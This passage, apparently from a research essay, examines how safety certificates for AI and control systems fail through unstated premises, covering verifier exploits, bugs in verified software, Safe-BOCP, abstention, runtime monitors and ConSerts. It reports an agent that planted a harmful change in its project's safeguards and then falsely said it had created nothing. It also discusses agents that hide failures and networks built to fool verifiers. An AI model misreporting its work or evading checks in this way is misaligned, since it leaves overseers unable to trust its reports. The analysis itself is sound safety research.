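People, markets and other AI systems are harder to allow for because they respond to what the agent does. Suppose a trading agent has sold 1,000 shares at a time, and the price has never fallen by more than 1 per cent. If the fall is at most proportional to the size of the sale, selling 5,000 shares would lower the price by at most 5 per cent. But other traders may have learned from the same sales that supplied this data to recognise when the agent is selling and sell ahead of it, so the price could fall much further.

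Some of those who respond may want the agent to fail. In the example with 1,000 actions, an opponent who knew the certificate's mistakes and could influence the agent's choice could steer it towards one. The risk could then reach 63 per cent even if rewards were unrelated to the errors.

Bengio and colleagues' harm bound doesn't require a fixed environment, because a theory can describe how the world responds to everything the agent has done. But a theory of a market whose traders learn is likely to be much longer than one that treats the price as a fixed function of the sale. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives the longer theory less weight, and the guardrail has to be more cautious.

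### Actions without a useful distance

A Lipschitz constant requires a distance between actions. The drone's gains are numbers, so the distance between them is easy to define. For text and code, one option is to count the characters that differ, but a single character can change what a text means or what a program does. Philipp found an example in drat-trim, a program that checks proofs that a logical formula has no solution. It treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8 instead of −10. As a result, it accepted a one-line proof that a formula had no solution, even though the formula had one.

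Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 1, and changing one character can take the score from 1 to 0. The Lipschitz constant L must then be at least 1 per character. With a threshold of 0.5, a text with a perfect score can certify only texts that differ from it by at most half a character. No other text is that close, so the certificate is valid but doesn't extend to any new text.

A neural network could instead supply a distance that places texts with similar meanings close together. But the certificate would then assume that danger changes smoothly with this distance, which may not hold for two instructions to transfer money that differ only in the account number.

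### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Without a distance or some other structure relating actions, results from one action reveal nothing about another, so an agent can learn what an action does only by trying it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what happens to agents that keep learning this way.

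At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its value V is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν whose probabilities a computer can calculate,

V*(ν, history) − V^π(ν, history) → 0 with probability 1,

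where V* is the value of the best policy from the agent's current position. This is a modest standard in one respect. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem's only condition on the true environment is the No Heaven Assumption, which says that the agent's value never approaches 1. If this holds, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with probability at least some ε > 0. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, since an advanced agent that can't destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities.

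The proof resembles the earlier construction of an unsafe function that fits every drone flight, except that the untested action leads to maximum reward instead of disaster. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times. A computer could simulate an environment that matches the real one until the eleventh attempt and then gives maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt can't tell the two environments apart, and it would remain far from optimal in the simulated one. The guarantee covers both environments, so the agent has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every attempt. It therefore tries every computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this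 limit is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only on average over time. Either destruction happens or the opportunities for it no longer recur at a steady rate. They also state that their results hold for all known asymptotically optimal agents even without the No Heaven Assumption.

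The theorem doesn't show that every curious agent will come to harm. The destruction could come after any useful lifetime, and "incapacitated" can describe a harmless outcome. An agent whose designers can rule out some environments in advance also doesn't need the guarantee. The paper goes too far in applying its results to any agent that can't exclude a computable environment in advance. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

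In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the second action never giving a reward and 25 per cent to it giving 1 from the start. Trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After an unsuccessful attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99 per cent confident that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt now has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying and accepts a small chance of missing a permanent improvement.

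SafeOpt makes a similar concession by looking only for the best reachable setting. But it can infer from the premises L and B which untried settings are safe. For a general agent, someone has to supply an equivalent premise. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, its rewards at least match the mentor's and it almost stops asking. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are among those Mentee considers. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, Mentee needs a trustworthy mentor.

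### Premises missing from the list

Certificates can also fail because of unstated premises. For example, verifiers for neural networks can prove that no small change to an image will alter the label a network gives it. Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to exploit these rounding errors.

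Researchers darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. Tiny random adjustments could then push the image over the boundary. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five standard ways of computing the network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with handwritten digits and 66 with small colour photographs. They deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, as a search that rewards errors would, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary images.

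In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) later found a larger gap. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while in double precision it comes to 1. The order of addition can also change the result. They built networks with hidden detectors for these differences. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. On one graphics processor, another network's accuracy switched between the same two figures depending on whether it processed images one at a time or in batches of ten.

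Szász and colleagues tested eight verification methods, one of them in three configurations. Each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. These networks had to be designed to deceive, and none of the tested computing environments triggered the hidden behaviour in the hardest one. But the results refute the unstated premise that a proof about the ideal network also applies to the one people run. Szász and colleagues expect that practical verifiers will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, which would add to the list of premises.

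The same problem affects conventional software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. More than eight months of searching turned up 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

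One server crashed because its developers assumed that a single read from the network would always return a whole message. Another system relied on the network never duplicating messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In a third, if the proving program crashed, the surrounding tool reported that the software had passed. A specification bug came from a test that checked the wrong variable and could never fail.

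Verification did help. Fonseca and colleagues also counted 12 protocol bugs among the 555 bugs users reported in four unverified systems over a year. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Their finding is that the bugs in the verified systems were mostly at the edges of what had been proved.

A certificate can also be true but irrelevant to the harm that occurs. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack on classifiers that certify a radius around each image. No change smaller than this radius can alter the label, where the size of a change is measured by adding up the changes to all the pixels. The attack used larger changes that were still hard to see, such as smooth shifts in brightness. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a hook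 and issued a large certified radius. The certificate was still correct, because every image within that radius of the altered image also received the label "hook".

They compared the average radii of normal and altered images at several levels of the random noise that this type of classifier adds:

| Dataset | Noise level | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
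| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues report that the altered images had larger radii on average, but this is not true in the last two rows. On ImageNet they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each image, which may have weakened the attack. Even so, a user who took a large radius as a sign of a correct label would often have been wrong.

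Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that searches for small changes to an input that alter its label, and uses certificates to skip regions certified to contain none. The attack found the smallest such changes 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks.

A more capable agent interacts with more software, hardware and people, so its certificate depends on more premises that someone could overlook. In 2026, AI developers discovered that some test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not.

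### Can capable systems find the false premises?

The same abilities could make certificates safer if developers use AI systems to look for false premises before anyone relies on them. There is good evidence that this works for software.

AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in the programming language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of the program. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to find faults. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program almost 106 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, one in the supporting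 software that all compiled Lean programs rely on and the other in the part that reads archive files.

Another flaw was found while a security company was testing code review with GPT-5.6. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean's logical definition of a text operation did not match the compiled code. Anyone who allowed compiled code in a proof could use the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

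Philipp had AI agents write and verify programs that check the answers of other verification tools. The project found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers (programs that search for solutions to logical formulas). It reported most of them on 18 November 2026, and developers had fixed several within three days. Each repair also helps the tool's other users.

These successes have limits. Philipp tested the project's safeguards by planting defects. The verified checker and a check on translations between tools stopped all 44 defects aimed at them. The ordinary tools that enforced the project's rules missed 14 of 17 defects until Philipp fixed the tools. Nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so they may share blind spots. One agent, asked to attack the safeguards, planted a harmful change but reported that it had created nothing. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent's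 account of which premises are sound.

AI systems also seem weaker at finding what a specification leaves out. *Mjolnir* (2026) tested AI agents on firmware that a chip uses to check its other software. With two models, the agents initially found 18 and 19 of 34 known security bugs, far more than simpler systems did. Ten of the bugs that both runs missed mainly involved requirements in outside specifications or hardware conditions that had to hold across restarts. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that AI-written security software passed all 49,280 of its proof checks but still had some defects, including a key calculation with parts in the wrong order.

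Software is also a favourable case because testers can crash a program millions of times without hurting anyone. The drone's operator can't test B this way. A simulator has the same limits for an AI system as for the norm estimators. Finding an omission in a world model may require knowledge that neither the system nor its developers have.

Finding most of the errors may not be enough either. If a certificate has 20 false premises and an AI system finds each with an independent probability of 90 per cent, it will find all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps whatever behaviour earns the most reward could then exploit a remaining error without anyone, including the agent, recognising the error.

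## Ways to weaken, check or monitor the assumptions

Any review will miss some false assumptions, so designers also try to limit how much depends on them. They can choose assumptions that people can judge, design the system to tolerate some violations, make it more cautious in unfamiliar situations, watch for signs that an assumption is false, or document what each component relies on. Each of these methods replaces one assumption with another, which is sometimes much easier to defend.

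### Premises that engineers can judge

Fiedler and colleagues designed LoSBO to keep its safety rule separate from the model that guides its search. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several safety limits at once and tests it on a real car. Both groups want engineers to be able to judge whether an assumption is realistic, even if they usually can't prove it.

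The car, an Opel Astra, steered itself around a closed track, reaching about 55 km/h on the straights. Three parameters determined how its controller corrected steering errors. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. After a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre, it also had to turn at no more than 0.2 radians per second, because faster turning suggests an unstable controller. Each limit had its own L and noise bound, and the algorithm tried a new setting only if it could certify from earlier measurements that the setting would meet both limits.

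In 15 laps with one adjustable parameter, the algorithm found a setting that scored 70 per cent better than the initial one. In another 13 laps with all three parameters adjustable, it improved on that run's starting point by about 28 per cent. The car never broke either limit. In simulation, however, a version of SafeOpt for several constraints also had no violations in 100 runs of each task, so the study doesn't show that the Lipschitz rule was safer in practice.

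The rule gave the engineers more freedom. They could re-tune the kernel during a search, which would have invalidated SafeOpt's certificate, although re-tuning sometimes led to worse settings. They could also choose the next setting while the car was still on the current lap, provided they certified it using only data from completed laps.

The values of L came from simulations and expert knowledge. For the turning rate, Menn and colleagues used L = 3 in simulation but 1.5 on the car. If 3 was the right value for the car and the noise bound was 0.1, as in simulation, the earlier shortfall formula implies that a certified setting could have turned the car at up to 0.3 radians per second. The noise assumption is also in doubt, because communication faults sent the algorithm some false measurements. Menn and colleagues consider the method robust to these errors because no violation followed.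 But the proof doesn't cover a setting certified from a reading that is wrong by more than the noise bound, so the lack of violations may be partly luck.

This makes exploration slow. With the simulation's values, a measurement can certify settings at most (0.2 − 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.033 away, where each parameter's full range is 1. That figure assumes the car doesn't turn at all after the displacement. At that distance per step, crossing one parameter's range would take at least 30 steps.

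Separating safety from performance could carry over well to general AI, because developers could replace or retrain the part that optimizes reward without redoing the certificate. Finding assumptions that people can judge is harder. An engineer can judge how sharply a car's turning rate responds to a gain, and might do the same for an agent that sets a voltage or a drug dose, but free text has no comparable quantity.

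### A permitted rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents Safe-BOCP, an algorithm that makes no assumptions about how irregular the function is. In exchange, it allows a chosen share α of its T trials to be unsafe. Stenger and colleagues place methods that allow a limited number of unsafe trials between safe optimisation and constrained optimisation, which restricts only the final answer.

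Conformal prediction is a family of methods that adjust a model's stated uncertainty according to how often it has been wrong. Safe-BOCP applies this idea to the confidence multiplier β. It keeps a running number Δ, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one:

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(e_t − α′).

Here e_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η controls the size of the adjustment. The internal target α′ is slightly stricter than α:

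α′ = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1).

Safe-BOCP treats Δ as the share of a normal distribution that its intervals should cover. If Δ is 0.95, β is 1.96. If Δ is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm uses the model's estimate without any margin. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm can choose only from the starting set.

One of the experiments uses T = 50, α = 0.3 and η = 2. With these values, α′ is about 0.276, so an unsafe trial adds 1.45 to Δ and a safe one subtracts 0.55. If Δ starts at 0 and the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.45 and the algorithm retreats to the starting set. One safe trial there lowers Δ to 0.90 and β to about 1.6, and a second lowers β to about 0.45.

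No trial can be unsafe while Δ is at least 1, so Δ never exceeds 1 + η(1 − α′). Given this bound, adding up the updates shows that at most Tα trials are unsafe, or 15 out of 50 in the example. The proof uses only the number of violations, so a bad kernel can waste trials without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee would hold even if the function changed between trials, as long as the starting set stayed safe.

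When measurements are noisy, the algorithm treats a trial as unsafe if its reading falls below a threshold set above the true safety limit. With 25 trials and normally distributed noise, setting the threshold about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit gives at least a 90 per cent chance of catching every violation. The operator has to know how often large errors occur or estimate this from separate noise samples.

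Zhang and colleagues compared Safe-BOCP with SafeOpt on an artificial function whose norm they knew. With the right kernel and a valid bound B on that norm, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached about 83 per cent of the best possible score. Safe-BOCP, which was allowed two unsafe trials, reached 84.5 per cent, so an operator would gain little by giving up SafeOpt's stricter guarantee. Safe-BOCP's benefit appeared when both algorithms used a kernel suited to a function about three times smoother than the real one. SafeOpt then scored higher but exceeded the permitted violation rate, while Safe-BOCP stayed within it and reached about 87.5 per cent.

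Two more realistic tests gave similar results. In one, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and any rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt, with an assumed norm of 3, made unsafe recommendations although its target was zero, while Safe-BOCP kept unsafe recommendations to its chosen rates. In the other, a simulated chemical reactor, Safe-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because more noise made it more cautious.

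Permitting a certain rate of unsafe trials works poorly when the harm is irreversible. At a rate of 10 per cent, a search with 30 flights could crash three drones, and the first crash might end the search. Safe-BOCP also detects an unsafe trial only after making it, and counts a slight violation the same as a disaster. Zhang and colleagues mention drug discovery as an application, where an unsafe trial could cause side effects in patients.

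Safe trials also make the algorithm less cautious. In the example with T = 50, 20 safe trials would lower Δ to about −11, and the algorithm could then run nine unsafe trials in a row before retreating to the starting set.

An operator also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a tiny α. The theorem is stated for any α above zero, but its proof fails if α′ is negative, and keeping α′ at zero or above requires Tα to be greater than 1. So the strictest target that the proof supports still permits one unsafe trial. A stricter target would mean guaranteeing no violations on a completely unknown function, which no algorithm can do once it leaves the starting set.

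For general AI, the method suits frequent, minor and reversible errors, such as bad recommendations. It also requires someone to notice every violation, because an agent that could hide its failures would lower Δ and gain more freedom.

### Abstaining and asking for help

An agent can also decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with a policy that already works well in familiar situations. For each new input, the agent either commits to following the policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives at most 1 but can lose any amount, since a single mistake may do far more harm than any success does good.

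The agent measures unfamiliarity as distance from a reference input where the policy is known to work. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing has a known Lipschitz constant L. The agent draws a trusted region around the reference input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there does harm.

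Unlike SafeOpt, which acts only where it has evidence of safety, this agent acts anywhere in the trusted region where it lacks evidence of harm, and relies on the region's size to keep mistakes tolerable. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of decisions, T. For two-dimensional inputs, T = 10,000 and L = 2, a single decision could lose up to about 19, compared with a maximum gain of 1. Because the radius doesn't depend on L, the agent would enter the same region if the true L were 20, but a single decision could then lose about 190.

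Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret tends to zero if inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Average regret is the reward the agent misses per decision compared with always making the better choice. But learning becomes very slow when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors and very distant inputs, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many decisions with two dimensions and 4,096 times as many with ten.

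They also prove that caution has limits. Consider two worlds in which every input is far from the reference point. In one, committing always gives a reward of 1, and in the other it causes a large loss. The agent can't distinguish them until it commits. If it never commits, it misses every reward in the good world, and if it commits even once, it may incur the large loss, so no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret in both worlds.

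Liaw and Plaut list the assumptions of a known L, independent inputs and smooth rewards among their limitations. The assumption that abstaining is always safe may be harder to satisfy. A surgical robot, one of their examples, may not be able to stop safely mid-operation.

Asking a mentor for help, as Cohen and colleagues' agents do, can be a better fallback than doing nothing. But Liaw and Plaut point out that human supervision may become impractical as the number of AI systems grows. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks about one per cent of them, a mentor who needs five minutes for each answer has more than eight hours of work. The mentor also has to answer while the agent can still act safely, and be right about the cases that the agent finds unfamiliar.

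General AI systems could use both methods for tasks that can wait, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The difficulty is recognising unfamiliar inputs, because a distance measure that misses one dangerous detail, such as a changed account number, would place the request inside the trusted region.

### Alarms and fallbacks

A monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, does this for machines that combine software with physical motion. It takes a mathematical model with a proven safety property and derives conditions that successive sensor readings must meet if the machine behaves as modeled. If a reading violates a condition, the machine switches to a fallback. Engineers then don't have to assume that the model will always be right, but they must still assume that the monitor will detect problems early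 enough and that the fallback will work.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its safety proof assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 8 metres per second every second. Under that assumption it can stop in 25 metres, so it may wait until an obstacle is 25 metres away before it brakes. On a wet road, the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration. A monitor that checks the speed ten times a second would detect this almost immediately, but the car now needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The fallback can't prevent the collision because it is to brake, which relies on the same false assumption.

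For an alarm to be in time, the distance from danger when the premise first visibly fails has to satisfy

distance from danger > speed of approach × (detection time + response time).

The tank from the earlier example starts at 20 degrees and must stay below 50. Its designer assumed that it heats by at most 2 degrees a minute, but the true figure is 3. A reading of 23 degrees after one minute reveals the mistake. If the heater takes another two minutes to shut down, the temperature peaks at 29 degrees, and the monitor has worked. But if the contents begin to react at 45 degrees and then heat by 10 degrees a minute, the tank reaches 50 in half a minute, too soon for the same monitor and shutdown to prevent it. To know in advance that the monitor is fast enough, the designer needs an upper limit on the rate of heating, which is the kind of number that was already in doubt.

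In safe exploration, evidence that an assumption is wrong often arrives only after the risk has been taken. LoSBO, for example, measures a setting by trying it. With a noise-free score of 5, a threshold of 3 and an assumed L of 10, a setting 0.1 away should score at least 4. A score between 3 and 4 would therefore prove L wrong without breaking the safety limit. At a distance of 0.2, the longest step allowed, the lowest score consistent with L is 3, so any score low enough to refute L is already a violation.

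An operator can leave room for a warning by taking shorter steps than the estimated Lipschitz constant allows. If the estimate is 10, the operator could certify settings with L = 20 and stop the search as soon as two measurements show a slope steeper than 10. If the true constant were 15, the search would stay safe and might reveal that the estimate was too low. If it were 30, the first step could still be unsafe. The monitor helps only when the error in the estimate is smaller than the added margin, and that margin slows exploration.

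Assumptions about rare events are especially hard to monitor. Suppose a certificate assumes that each action has at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, but the true chance is one in 1,000. The agent still has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 actions without a disaster. If the disaster has no milder forms or early signs, monitoring will detect nothing unusual until it happens.

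False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that makes 100 independent checks a second, each with a one in a million chance of a false alarm, has about a 30 per cent chance of raising at least one in any given hour. Loosening its limits would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings. If the fallback is risky, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, frequent false alarms could make the system less safe.

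Ammann includes monitoring in the plans for Safeguarded AI as an extra layer of defence. Tools would check whether observations fit the mathematical model of the environment and flag anomalies that might affect safety. This could work well for a power grid, where voltages and temperatures often drift before equipment fails. But a general agent that acts through many computer systems may do irreversible damage within seconds, and the model may not include the warning signs. The fallback for such an agent must also stay out of the agent's control.

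### Demands and guarantees between components

Many assumptions in one component's safety proof are claims about another component. A proof that a robot brakes safely may depend on its camera detecting people quickly, even though the camera's manufacturer knows nothing about the robot. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for systems whose components may come from different suppliers and connect only during operation.

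Engineers prepare a ConSert for each component in advance. It lists the guarantees the component can offer, what each guarantee requires of other components, and any conditions to check at runtime. When the components connect, software compares these requirements with the available guarantees and determines the strongest guarantee the whole system can support. If a condition later fails, the system falls back to a weaker guarantee.

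A warehouse robot could have a fast mode, a slow mode and a stopped mode. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and people may step out 1.5 metres ahead of it. In fast mode, at 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre to brake, so the camera must detect people within 0.25 seconds. In slow mode, at 0.5 metres per second, it can stop within 0.6 metres even if detection takes a full second. With a camera guaranteed to detect people within half a second, the robot may move only in slow mode. If a runtime check finds that the lens is dirty, the guarantee no longer applies and the robot stops.

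Writing down each component's demands would help with mistakes like those Fonseca and colleagues found at the interfaces of verified software. One system relied on the network never duplicating messages, and a written demand would have prompted someone to ask whether the network guaranteed that. But a ConSert can only compare the demands its designers thought to include, and it can't establish that a supplier's guarantee is true. The more guarantees a system relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If it relies on 20, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 82 per cent.

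Some demands also cannot be met. An engineer could write a ConSert for SafeOpt that demands a valid bound B on the norm, but no other component could guarantee the bound and no runtime check could confirm it. If the engineer applied the rules strictly, the search would never start. That would at least reveal that the bound is unsupported, which is hidden when B is just a constant in the code.

Ammann faces a similar problem in trying to make proofs useful outside the organisation that produced them. Before a regulator accepts a company's safety case, or one team builds on another's verified component, they need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. Ammann is also interested in proofs that outsiders can check without seeing confidential information. The premises of such proofs would still have to be public so that outsiders could compare them with the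 conditions in which the system will run.

For AI systems, explicit contracts seem most useful when they cover the conditions around the model, such as what its tools can do, which accounts it can reach, and how quickly someone can revoke its access. Engineers can test many of these conditions while the system runs. A guarantee about the model's own behaviour is much harder to supply, and the supplier would have to renew it whenever retraining changed the model.

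### The premises that remain

A robot could combine these approaches by using LoSBO's rule to choose its settings, a monitor to test L, and a ConSert to stop it when the monitor fails. Its safety guarantee would then depend on the remaining assumptions of all three, unless one safeguard compensated for another's failure.

| Response | Premise removed | Premise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Premises that engineers can judge (LoSBO) | The norm bound B and a correct kernel | L and the noise bound are valid, and the starting set is safe |
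| Permitted rate of violations (Safe-BOCP) | Any limit on the function's irregularity | The starting set stays safe, violations are detected, and their harm is tolerable |
| Abstention | A cap on the loss from a single action | L is valid, distance reflects unfamiliarity, and doing nothing is safe |
| Asking for help | The agent can judge unfamiliar cases alone | The agent knows when to ask, and the mentor is right and answers in time |
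| Runtime monitoring (ModelPlex) | The model stays correct throughout operation | Evidence appears early enough, and the fallback doesn't need the false premise |
| Explicit demands and guarantees (ConSerts) | The components' unstated assumptions are compatible | The declared guarantees are true, and the list of demands is complete |
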